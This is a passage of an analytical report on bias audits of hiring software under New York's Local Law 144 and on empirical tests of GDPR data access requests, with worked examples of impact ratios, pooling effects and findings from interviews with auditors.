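The ratios for two tools have to be read the opposite way from the rest, because being selected by these tools is bad for the applicant. Both belong to HackerRank, which runs coding tests for employers. One looks for plagiarism and the other analyses images of candidates. If plagiarism software flags 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, the formula gives Black applicants a perfect ratio of 1 and white applicants 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues left both tools out of their analysis of ratios, but a job seeker who came across the audits might not notice the problem.

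The companies' own summaries could also mislead. One audit that used only test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green, for "clear". BABL AI declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The law does not require auditors to give a verdict, so such claims follow no common standard.

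### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Missing data is the most widespread problem in the published audits. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. People often decline to give this information, and some employers never ask for it.

The rules require auditors to report how many applicants are of unknown race or sex but exclude them from the ratios. Auditors may not estimate race or sex from other information. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that this ban applies even if the hiring tool itself makes such inferences. The ban prevents wrong guesses about people's race, but it means that an audit may describe only a minority of the people the tool assessed.

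Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing applicants could matter. They took each group in turn and supposed that everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to it. The group's true selection rate would be lowest if the tool had rejected all of these extra applicants and highest if it had selected them all:

selected ÷ (known + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

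Here "selected" and "known" are the numbers of the group's applicants in the audit, and "unknown" is the number of applicants with missing data. Dividing each limit by the highest selection rate of any group gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, and also assesses 50 people whose race is unknown. The audit would report a ratio of 0.9 for Black applicants. The table shows what the ratio would be under different assumptions about the 50 people of unknown race, with the rate for white applicants held at 50%.

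| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Selection rate for Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All Black, and the tool rejected them all | 45 ÷ 150 = 30% | 0.60 |
| All Black, and the tool selected them all | 95 ÷ 150 = 63% | 1.27 |
| Half Black, and the tool rejected that half | 45 ÷ 125 = 36% | 0.72 |
| Half Black, and the tool selected that half | 70 ÷ 125 = 56% | 1.12 |

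The reported 0.9 could therefore represent a ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. At 1.27, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate, so white applicants would have the low ratio, at 0.79.

Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers made a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others (last two rows of the table). They consider this assumption unlikely to hold, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

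The 70% and 28% are the shares of ratios that could have been below 0.8 given the published figures, not the shares that were. Both are for the extreme case in which the tool rejected every missing applicant assigned to the group. Auditors could narrow the range considerably by reporting how many of the missing applicants the tool selected, which they often know even when they don't know the applicants' race. The law does not require them to report this number. Suppose the audit in the example had also reported that the tool selected 20 of the 50. The ratio would then be between 0.69, if the 30 rejected applicants were Black and the 20 selected were not, and 1.08, if the 20 selected were Black and the 30 rejected were not.

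Audits often give no ratio for the smallest groups, because auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers used this option for 20% of the ratios in *Null Compliance*, mostly those of indigenous groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) compares the 2% threshold with the city's census figures. Both authors work for Eticas, which sells audit software. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 0.2% of New Yorkers, so an audit whose applicants mirrored the city's population could always omit them. People of two or more races make up 3.4%, but such an audit could also omit them when it combines race with sex, because the men and the women each fall below 2%.

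The rule's threshold is a share of the data, not a number of people. The usual justification is that ratios for small groups are unreliable, which is true when a group has 17 applicants. But in an audit of a million applicants, a group of 15,000 would also fall below the threshold, even though its ratio would be very precise.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Many employers rent the same tool, and Local Law 144 lets an auditor combine their data. This helps when each employer has few applicants, but a disparity in one job can disappear from the combined data if another job has the opposite disparity. In the following example, the same tool screens applicants for two jobs.

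| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Second job | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |

The first job's impact ratio falls well short of the four-fifths rule, but the pooled audit reports a ratio of 0.9, comfortably above the 0.8 threshold. A Black applicant for the first job would learn nothing from that audit about the disadvantage they face.

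Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose an employer selects 80% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% for another. If 100 white and 20 Black people apply for the first, and 20 white and 100 Black people apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 70% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.43, although the employer selects both groups at the same rate within each job. An employer with a low pooled ratio may therefore have a fair objection to it.

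Employers also use the same scores differently. The civil-liberties group NYCLU gives the example of one employer that interviews everyone with a score above five and another that considers only scores of nine or more. Some employers also adjust the vendor's tool with their own data. A pooled audit of these employers can therefore be inaccurate for every one of them. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its posted audit, and in 62% of audits they could not identify the job.

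### Four million applications to pymetrics

A large set of real applications shows the same effect as the invented two-job example. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications that pymetrics, a hiring-software vendor, screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings.

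Applicants to these employers played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its own database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Applicants without a recommendation were unlikely to advance, since the average position attracted about 2,400 applications.

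The researchers first pooled all the data, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they also limited the expected share of false positives among the flagged positions to 5%.

| Applicants | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
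|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

Every pooled ratio is at least 0.9, and the company's earlier research had also found no gap that would prompt legal scrutiny. Yet 10.6% of the positions tested showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions attracted many applicants, so 31% of the Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications.

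Chance is a poor explanation for these results. The correction allows for about four false alarms among the 82 positions, and random error would not flag 82 positions for Black applicants and only four for white applicants. Without the correction, the number flagged for Black applicants rises to 136, or 17.6%. The researchers note that an enforcement agency might find the uncorrected figure just as relevant, because the agency could investigate individual employers.

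Pooling by occupation was not enough to reveal the problem either. When the researchers sorted positions into broad categories such as management, sales and legal work, only architecture and engineering had an average ratio below 0.8 for any racial group. The guidance for Local Law 144 does not discuss the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position, and its worked example appears to merge data across jobs and employers. An auditor who followed that example with the pymetrics data could have published the reassuring ratios in the third column.

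Race was missing for 60% of the applicants, so the ratios for individual positions have the same uncertainty as those in New York's audits. At least 30% of the applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal standing. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job and did not know whom the employers hired. Other vendors' tools, such as CV screeners, may produce different results.

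Testing each position separately also has a drawback, because it leaves out positions with too few applicants. The researchers required at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, so they could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. An audit that reported only on individual positions would miss a small, consistent disadvantage spread over many jobs with few applicants. Pooled figures help detect that, so there is a good case for publishing both pooled and position-level results.

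The data show how an audit metric can fail. But they end six months before New York's rules took effect, so we cannot use them to determine whether the law changed how employers or vendors behaved.

### What the required metric leaves out

For tools that only produce scores, audits compare the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers rarely choose the top half of their applicants. DCWP's first draft of the rules would have had audits compare the groups' average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that both methods can miss a disparity. They work for Holistic AI, so they know the audits well but also have a commercial interest in more elaborate ones.

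In their simplest example, two groups have the same average and median score of 50, but one group's scores cluster tightly (a standard deviation of 2) while the other's are widely spread (a standard deviation of 18). A cut-off of 70 admits practically nobody from the first group and about 13% of the second. A cut-off of 40 admits everyone in the first group and 71% of the second, which puts the second group below the four-fifths line. The ratio that audits must report is 1 in both cases, so it reveals neither disparity.

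They then examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a fixed cut-off of 50 out of 100. They looked at sex and ethnicity separately, which gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8. In three of these, a disparity appeared at the cut-off but not at the median. In the fourth, a disparity for Asian candidates appeared only at the median.

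Using the median led to the same verdict as using the company's cut-off in 16 of 20 comparisons, more than the theoretical examples suggest. One of the three misses was marginal, with a ratio of 0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the cut-off. But this company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the two methods should agree most often. An employer that interviews only the top few per cent could see much larger differences.

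Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off, then reporting either the average or the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.8. For one of the ten models, the ratio for Black candidates reached 0.8 at only a third of the possible cut-offs. The researchers accept that an auditor who knows the real cut-off can use it instead. Using the real cut-off is difficult in a pooled audit, where each employer may have a different one.

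Even a ratio calculated at the right cut-off measures only whether a tool selects groups at similar rates. A tool could select the best-qualified white applicants and pick Black applicants at random, and still have a ratio of 1 if it selected the same share of each group. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that recruiters and interviewers can also widen or narrow a gap after the tool has produced its scores. They note that auditors depend on data from the company they audit, and that the rules don't require this data to be recent or to come from New York. The mix of applicants in some published audits made them suspect that the data came from elsewhere.

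Narrowing the gap between groups can also make a model less accurate for everyone. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several methods of reducing gaps between groups in models that predict outcomes such as income from US census surveys. One method, which sets a different cut-off for each group to equalise error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served group. The experiment did not involve hiring tools or New York's ratio, but Local Law 144's audits could miss a similar loss because they do not measure accuracy.

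### Changes from 2023 to 2024

Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, which limits what the yearly audits can show about whether tools improved after the law took effect. Some of the other 12 employers and vendors may have ignored the yearly duty, but others may not have been required to publish a new audit. An employer that stopped using its tool did not need one, vendors never had a duty to publish, and a report from December 2023 was not yet due for renewal when the search ended in early November 2024.

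The pairs are of limited use for tracking employers. Only five concern a particular employer's use of a tool: Burlington, Citizens, JetBlue, Morgan Stanley and the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The other eight cover vendors' products in general. Almost all the pairs had the same auditor and type of data in both years, which should have made comparison easier, but some 2024 audits appeared to use applicants from the same period as the year before, others used newer applicants, and others mixed the two.

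The reports also lacked version numbers or other details that would show whether a vendor had changed its tool between audits. The law requires the date on which the employer first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. A reader could not tell whether a ratio that rose from one year to the next meant the tool had improved, and an unchanged ratio might mean only that the auditor had analysed the same applicants twice.

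## What happens when people request their data under the GDPR

A New York bias audit reports on thousands of applicants as a group, so applicants can't learn from it how the software treated their own application. The GDPR lets people ask about their own case. Researchers and volunteers have tested this right, and the weaker one that preceded it, by sending requests to hundreds of websites, app makers and other organisations and recording the replies. In most of these tests, about a fifth of the organisations never replied, and many of the rest sent only part of the data they held.

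An organisation can hand over someone's data without explaining how it used them. Suppose software rejects a job applicant, who then sends an access request. The employer might supply her CV, her test answers and her score of 43 out of 100, but not tell her which answers lowered the score, how much each one counted or what score she had needed. The GDPR requires that sort of explanation only for certain automated decisions, and most tests of access requests did not look for it. *Data subject rights as a research methodology*, a review of 32 studies that gathered data through such requests, found that most aimed to measure legal compliance.

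### How often organisations reply

The basic test is to open an account, use the service for a while, ask for the data and wait. *Shattering one-way mirrors*, by Ausloos and Dewitte, describes how three law students at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, did this with 66 online services between February and July 2017, when an older EU directive still governed access. The students sent reminders at least once a month to companies that had not replied. Eventually 74% of the services replied, though 36% of the replies took more than 30 days. The students considered 67% of the replies insufficient and rated only 22% of the answers satisfactory.

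When advanced law students with supervisors requested their data, no company gave a complete answer the first time. Several mistook the request for a request to leave the service, and some deleted the accounts of people who had only asked to see their data. One sharing-economy platform said it received this type of question "once or twice a year" and that laws like this were the reason it had incorporated in the United States. An ordinary customer would probably have given up sooner than the students did.

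For *Collectively exercising the right of access* (2018), Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten recruited people who did not work on data protection. Five volunteers and two of the researchers sent 106 requests, mostly by post and mostly to Dutch organisations, under the Dutch law that applied before the GDPR. The recipients included city councils, banks, shops and the national railway. About 80% of the requests eventually got an answer, roughly half of them within the legal limit of four weeks. The letters also asked why the organisation held the data, where it had got them and who it had shared them with. Only 22% of the organisations answered all of these questions. The volunteers rated the completeness of the replies 2.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

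Inexperience probably explains part of this. Some organisations, including an energy network company with about two million customers, told the volunteers that they had never had an access request before. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy laws, cites interviews in which some large companies reported fewer than 100 requests a year.

Online advertising is a harder case because the companies that track people across websites usually have no account for them, only an identifier in a cookie, a small file in the browser. For *A Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising after the GDPR*, Urban, Tatang and colleagues used an automated browser to visit websites and collect these identifiers. They wrote to 38 advertising and tracking companies in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and again that September. Only 21 of the 38 disclosed information within the deadline,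 and 13 sent a copy of the data.

Over the summer, the number of companies that granted access fell from 14 to 8, while the number that said they held no data rose from 7 to 13. The companies may have started deleting data sooner. They may also have learned that saying they hold no data ends the correspondence, and the person who asked can rarely prove otherwise.

A later test found that large websites had become quicker to respond. In *Needle in the Haystack*, Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023) tested 27 sites between September 2022 and March 2023, partly with an invented user. The average wait was six and a half days. Of the 27 sites, 63% provided data and six never answered. Reddit answered, but its download link expired before the stated date. It refused a second request because it allowed only one a month, and the link from the third request expired immediately.

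*How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann, 2020) reports the longest-running test. The researchers sent access requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps in three rounds between 2015 and 2019.

| Study | Requests sent | Recipients | Share that replied | Quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ausloos and Dewitte | 2017 | 66 online services | 74% | 22% of answers satisfactory |
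| Mahieu and colleagues | Before May 2018 | Mostly Dutch organisations (106 requests) | About 80% | 22% answered every question |
| Urban and colleagues | June and September 2018 | 38 advertising and tracking companies | 86–89% by the deadline | 34% sent a copy of the data in time |
| Kröger and colleagues | 2015, 2018 and 2019 | Vendors of 225 apps | 74–81% | 15–53% of requests fulfilled |
| Pöhn and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 27 websites | 78% | 63% provided data |

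The reply rates are similar, considering how different the recipients were. *Let My Data Go* (2026), a study of data brokers, reports a range of 55% to 93% across a wider set of GDPR tests. The figures in the last column are much less comparable because each team defined a good reply differently. For example, Kröger and colleagues accepted a credible statement that the vendor no longer held any data, which a stricter count of data received would exclude.

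Some app vendors that ignored access requests still answered other email. Kröger and colleagues wrote to these vendors again under another name, offering to promote their apps on a blog or YouTube channel. According to Help Net Security's *The state of GDPR compliance in the mobile app space*, 31% of the vendors that had ignored the first round of access requests answered this offer, as did 22% of those that had ignored the third, many within hours. The rest may have lacked the staff to deal with email at all.

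### How researchers check whether a reply is complete

People send access requests because they don't know what data an organisation holds, so they can't easily tell what a reply leaves out. Mahieu and colleagues got around this by comparing replies. Their volunteers sent five requests to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, including one about a particular flight and one about the airport's tracking of phones over Wi-Fi. Schiphol answered four of the five with the same letter, saying it had no personal data about the sender. An earlier Dutch study had praised one such letter as helpful, without others to compare it with. When the researchers wrote back to ask how an airport could handle luggage without personal data, Schiphol replied that it did keep luggage and boarding-pass data but deleted them a few days after the flight.

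The Dutch employee insurance agency also told a volunteer that it used none of her personal data. When she pointed out that, according to its own website, it processes the work and income history of every employee in the country, the agency sent her many pages of records, including detailed income data. The volunteers' 13 follow-up letters almost always got a specific answer, whereas only 3 of 16 initial requests for particular kinds of data did. Following up clearly helps, but anyone who didn't already know that the agency's first reply was wrong would have accepted it.

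Groups can pool this knowledge more easily than individuals can. *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights* describes around 30 cases in which campaigners, journalists and others used the right of access collectively. But each person has to make their own request, so someone has to recruit the participants and guide them through it. Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier (2021) propose in *Amplifying Privacy* that people delegate their requests instead.

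Researchers can check a platform's files more exactly by generating the data themselves. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) set up test accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and used software to watch and like short videos and log each one. They ran about 30 sessions per platform in late 2024, then compared the logs with the files each platform supplied on request. TikTok's files contained every video, and YouTube's contained 99.5%. Instagram's files were complete for the home feed but listed none of the videos watched in the separate feed for reels, its short videos.

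Volunteers in eight countries gave the researchers their own downloads, which varied in ways that the test accounts could not reveal. The TikTok users had all used the app for at least 450 days, but some had received about 180 days of viewing history and others about 455, even within Germany and within France. Instagram usually supplied either one week or two. None of the three platforms stated in the files why it collected the data, how long it would keep them or who else received them, all of which Article 15 requires.

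These gaps also affect research, because social scientists increasingly ask volunteers to donate their downloads. Dewitte and Ausloos, in *Chronicling GDPR Transparency Rights in Practice*, count this among the main uses of the right today. A researcher who measured Instagram use from donated files would find almost no viewing by someone who watches only reels. Karnam and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of researchers who had worked with such files had doubts about their reliability.

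Data donation also inflates estimates of how many people use the right of access. Karnam and colleagues surveyed 400 people in Germany, France, Italy and Spain and found that 29% had requested their data at some point, a fifth of them to take part in a study. The respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research, so the share in the general population is probably much lower.

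Repeating a request years later can also reveal omissions. In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, Pöhn and Gruschka (2025) compared what seven large services sent to two long-standing users in November 2018 and November 2023. Amazon's 2023 reply contained 44 new files of old data, such as orders from 2012 and viewing records from 2014. Amazon had evidently left these out in 2018, when the users could not have noticed. Apple had done the same on a smaller scale. Microsoft's 2023 reply was still thin and lacked basic account data. None of the seven services met every requirement the researchers checked.

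The same paper summarises a study by Bowyer and colleagues (2022), in which ten people each filed four or five requests and encountered non-compliance and low-quality replies. So the shortfall occurs whether researchers or members of the public make the requests.

A reply can contain a lot of data and still be hard to understand. One of Amazon's replies consisted of 15,906 files in 212 folders, and Pöhn and Gruschka thought that people without technical training would find Apple's files extremely hard to read. In the test by Urban and colleagues, an advertising company sent a table with columns named c1 to c36. Karnam and colleagues asked their 400 respondents what the GDPR's requirements for a reply meant to them. People wanted a concise reply to contain only what was important and a transparent one to contain everything, and a company can't fully satisfy both wishes with one document. The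 respondents also ranked the three platforms' files for clarity, usually putting Instagram's first, but the ranking is only relative, so they may not have understood any of the files well.

### Whether replies improved after 2018

Kröger and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because they approached the same vendors under the old rules and the new. Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020), a summary of their study, reports that 53% of replies were acceptable in 2018 and 41% in 2019. The paper's abstract gives a range of 15% to 53% across the three rounds. If both use the same definition, the figure for 2015 must be 15%. The share of acceptable replies would then have risen by 38 percentage points by the time the GDPR took effect and lost about a third of that gain within a year or so.

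The GDPR may not account for the whole rise, because the researchers also changed their letter. They wrote an informal message in 2015, but in 2018 and 2019 they cited the law and warned that they would notify the data protection authority if they got no answer. They accept that the law and the sterner letter probably both had an effect, and they can't separate the two. They also had no comparison group of vendors outside the GDPR's reach. The low starting point is uncertain too. Herrmann and Lindemann (2016), in *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*, tested 150 apps and 120 websites before the GDPR and found that, depending on the group, just under half of access requests or fewer got a satisfactory answer.

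The fall from 2018 to 2019 is harder to attribute to the wording of the letters, which had a similar tone in both rounds. Many companies had prepared for the GDPR in the months before it took effect and may have become less attentive afterwards. But over the whole study, 9% of the apps closed down and 27% of the researchers' accounts vanished, mostly without proper notice, so the last round is not quite comparable with the first.

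Comparisons between studies add little because the services, testers and standards were all different. The reply rate was 74% in the Belgian students' 2017 test and 78% in the test of 27 websites five years later. Pöhn and Gruschka compare the same services over time, but their first round took place six months after the GDPR took effect.

The clearest change since 2017 is that large platforms have automated their responses. In the Belgian test, only 4% of services answered through a download tool, and those answers were incomplete in many ways. By late 2024, TikTok produced its files immediately, and Instagram and YouTube took 10 to 15 minutes. *How to Drill Into Silos* (2024) describes a project that built a public collection of such files. Every successful request to a large service produced a result within six days, although Apple's process failed for one account and gave an incomplete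 result for the other. Large platforms have largely solved the problem of delay, so the remaining question is what data their engineers chose to include. Kröger and colleagues expect requests to smaller companies to go badly for as long as staff handle them by email.

### When an impostor asks

The right of access also gives strangers a way to obtain someone else's data. Urban and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019, one by Di Martino and colleagues and one by Cagnazzo and colleagues, in which researchers impersonated someone and asked companies for that person's data. The companies often failed to check who was asking and handed it over. The problem is older than the GDPR. In *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*, about 20% of website owners would have given the data to an impostor.

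Around three-quarters of the app vendors in the study by Kröger and colleagues did not check the requester's identity at all. One of them sent the researchers sensitive data about someone else, even though no one had tried to trick it.

A passport often can't prove that the requested data belongs to the person asking for it. It shows a name, while the records of the companies in the advertising study concern a cookie with no name attached. In the first round, six of these companies asked for a copy of an identity card and four for a signed affidavit. None of the companies that asked for a card explained how it would connect the name to the cookie. Two companies demanded both documents and then replied that they held no data. By then, the requester had given them more personal data than they had at the start. Some services in the Belgian test would not accept a copy with irrelevant details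 blacked out.

Identity checks that are too strict also do harm, because they deny people their own data. *Let My Data Go* describes an experiment in which researchers offered only an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, as proof of identity, and every company refused. The refusals were reasonable, since people in a household or an office can share one address, but they mean that some companies can track people by identifiers that those people cannot use to claim their data.

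A sensible check would therefore depend on how the organisation knows the person. Someone with an account can log in and confirm the request through a second channel. A rejected job applicant could write from the email address on the application and answer a question about it. Urban and colleagues note that official guidance expects a company to have "reasonable doubts" before it asks for more information. Logging in is the safest method, but it tends to lead people to a standard download, which can omit a lot, as the tests above show. Companies would still need to let people request the missing data from inside the account.

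### Why regulators and testers can reach different results

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published a coordinated review of the right of access in January 2025. The review relied largely on organisations' own answers, which can give a more favourable picture than test requests do, even if every organisation answers truthfully.

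Requesting data from an organisation shows how it handles that request, which may differ from the procedure it describes. Ziggo, a Dutch cable company, had a privacy policy that correctly explained the right of access. When a volunteer in a study by Mahieu and colleagues requested her data, a customer service representative phoned to ask whether she had a problem with her password. A complaints manager then phoned, also unsure what to do, and referred her to the website. She sent a more specific letter and a reminder, but nine months later she had no answer. If a regulator had asked Ziggo whether it had a process for access requests, the company could have pointed to its policy.

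Different people may also be answering the questionnaires and the requests. A regulator's questionnaire normally goes to the privacy or legal department, but in the Dutch test, customer service signed 25% of the replies and the privacy department only 13%. An organisation that gets two requests a year may also sincerely report no difficulties because nobody has complained, and none of the Dutch volunteers took their unanswered letters to the regulator.

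Testers can also be too harsh, or unlucky. They mostly choose popular consumer services, so they learn little about hospitals, small firms or employers. Some use invented identities, which a company may be right to distrust. Otto, a German online shop, deactivated the test account of Pöhn and colleagues before they could send a request. Judgements of completeness vary too. Pöhn and colleagues list Instagram among four services that fully met their criteria, but they also report that they could not find their comments and likes in its files.

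A regulator can inspect a company's database, so it can check far more than students can or a questionnaire allows. The most convincing test would be for an authority to send an ordinary request under a private name and compare the reply with the data the company holds. Kröger and colleagues wanted authorities to have the money and staff for comprehensive spot checks. New York's experience suggests that this would be worthwhile, since state auditors found far more potential violations than the city had at the same companies.

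### Data without an explanation

Much less is known about whether people can find out how an automated decision was made. The old Dutch law gave people a right to know the logic behind automatic processing of their data, but the four questions in the volunteers' standard letter did not cover it. Most of the other tests also focused on the data rather than the logic. None of the tests in this section involved software that had rejected someone for a job or a loan.

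Urban and colleagues asked the advertising companies whether they used the data for profiling, meaning the automated assessment of a person's traits or interests. Nine companies answered that question in the first round and six in the second. The researchers judged that six answers described the processing in enough detail to count as "meaningful information about the logic involved". One company said it did no profiling, which contradicted its privacy policy. The researchers could not check most of the other answers.

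Six adequate accounts from 38 companies is a low number, but it does not measure non-compliance. A company could argue that choosing which advert to show someone is not the kind of significant, solely automated decision that it has to explain, and the researchers note that companies did not have to answer all of their questions. A reply without an explanation is therefore another case of null compliance.

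The files do sometimes contain the results of profiling, which can be informative even without an explanation. One advertising company had put the researchers' automated browser in the category "Parenting - Millennial Mom". Amazon's shopping profiles for both of Pöhn and Gruschka's users contained the word "female", although one was a man. He could see that the label was wrong, but not how Amazon had arrived at it or whether it had ever changed what the site offered him. In hiring, an error like this might be the most useful thing an applicant could find, because the GDPR also lets people have inaccurate data corrected.

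The platforms that Karnam and colleagues examined disclosed almost nothing about why people saw particular adverts. Instagram named the advertisers that had used a person's data to reach them and indicated roughly how those advertisers had obtained it. TikTok gave reasons for individual adverts inside the app but left them out of its GDPR files. The duty to explain was unclear, and the researchers suggest only that this falls short of its spirit. They examined the files in late 2024, shortly before the Court of Justice defined "meaningful information", so their results, like those of the earlier tests, can't show whether companies have explained more since.

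*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that comes closest to the workplace. Content moderators review posts that may break a platform's rules, often for an outside contractor. Between November 2024 and March 2025, five moderators based in Kenya and Nigeria sent data requests to two such contractors, Teleperformance and Sama. They relied on the GDPR because both companies have offices in the EU and, the researchers argue, handle personal data that flow into or out of it. The project was a campaign as well as a study, since several authors belong to the moderators' union and the five moderators took part as fellow researchers.

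The requests produced documents the workers had never been able to get. Three received employment contracts, a fourth received a letter of appointment, and the two who had worked for Sama also received the non-disclosure agreements they had signed without being given a copy. The contracts showed that Teleperformance had hired one moderator as a "customer service representative" and given another a similar title. A union can use such evidence in a dispute over pay or health care, regardless of what it learns about the software.

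Getting the documents took months and expert help. Teleperformance required the workers to use an online form that could not handle requests for access and for portable data at the same time, and it replied from an address that did not accept responses. It once sent a worker a broken link to a new form. The workers sent up to three follow-ups, but only one of the five got more information as a result. People at the same company also received different documents. One Teleperformance worker never got a contract, and Sama's first reply to another worker left out a page of the non-disclosure agreement that contained 8 of its 17 clauses.

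The moderators learned least about how the companies had judged their work. Both companies monitored performance and offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay for meeting targets, but the contracts did not state the targets. Teleperformance told one worker that it deleted performance reviews, attendance records and system logs 12 or 20 months after someone left, so a former employee who waits too long may have nothing left to request. Sama removed a performance rating from one worker's files before sending them. It sent another worker her annual salary review, which gave her a performance rating of 0 and a raise of 1,400 Kenyan shillings a month but explained neither figure.

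## Interviews and fieldwork in New York and Spain

Test requests show what a company sends, but not how it decided what to include. Researchers have studied these decisions by interviewing hiring-software auditors in New York and by working with couriers and unions in Spain. The New York auditors described employers that concluded the law did not cover them, vendors that held back data, and clients that paid for an audit and never posted it. In Spain, the largest documented changes since 2021 came from the part of the rider law that presumes couriers are employees. The part about algorithms could do little for most couriers in its first four years because it relies on a works council, which self-employed people don't have.

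### Who took part in the New York interviews

*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. An earlier draft reports 16 interviewees and says the interviews ended in December 2023. The researchers sent 42 invitations, first to firms named in published audits and to people they knew, then to people the interviewees recommended. They also analysed 46 comments on DCWP's draft rules from January 2023, the last round of consultation.

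*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report on the same interviews, names most of the participants. Those named include Holistic AI and BABL AI, two of the three firms that produced more than half of the published reports Gerchick and colleagues collected. The researchers therefore interviewed some of the main firms in what was still a very small industry.

Most of the participants sell audits or advice about them, and a broader law with stricter enforcement would have brought them more business. Three firms each supplied two of the named participants, so the study has fewer than 17 separate vantage points. The study did not set out to interview employers or job seekers, so its account of employers' motives is second-hand. Some of the researchers had also taken a public position by commenting on the draft rules. Interviews like these can show that a practice exists and why people engage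 in it, but not how common it is.

### How the definition of an AEDT narrowed

Most auditors liked the aim of Local Law 144 but thought it worked badly, and many blamed its scope. *Auditing Work* reports that participants traced much of the failure to a "last-minute addition" of language about tools that "substantially assist" a decision. That phrase was already in the statute the council passed in 2021, but DCWP later added a three-part definition of it, which depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool's output.

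Among those who submitted public comments, the researchers identified 13 civil-society organisations, seven software developers, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms. Civil-society groups repeatedly asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Companies asked DCWP to keep it, and DCWP did. But DCWP did not accept one platform's proposal to let an internal team conduct the audit, or a vendor's objection to giving applicants ten days' notice. Labour unions hardly took part, and only a few comments discussed in detail what the rules would mean for job seekers.

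Participants who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. One, who worked for a company that prepares clients for audits, told Groves that heavy lobbying had narrowed the law's scope from its original intent. In the comments, companies asked for the outcome they got, which makes this account plausible but doesn't establish that DCWP chose the definition because they asked for it.

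The two accounts of the interviews give different reasons for another important change. Early proposals would have required vendors to have their tools audited, whereas the final law places the duty on employers. Groves attributes the switch to lobbying. *Auditing Work* attributes it mainly to the limits of the city's powers, because a city can regulate employers within its boundaries but most vendors are based elsewhere. Both explanations could be true, but they have different implications for state and national lawmakers, who would face the same lobbyists without the same limit on their powers.

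The interviewees' main complaint was that the definition depends on how a company describes its own hiring. One said that an employer can always point to a human who "ultimately clicks something". Another, an auditor, had heard prospective clients argue that the law did not apply because they used the tool only at an early stage. The auditor disagreed, because an early filter determines which candidates everyone else in the process sees.

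K.C. Halm, a lawyer whom Fleischer-Black interviewed for the Cybersecurity Law Report, made a similar argument. If software discards hundreds of applications and recruiters read only the remaining 30, the software's output alone arguably decided the discarded applications, which brings the tool back within the law's scope. The Spanish labour ministry applies the same reasoning to the GDPR in its guide.

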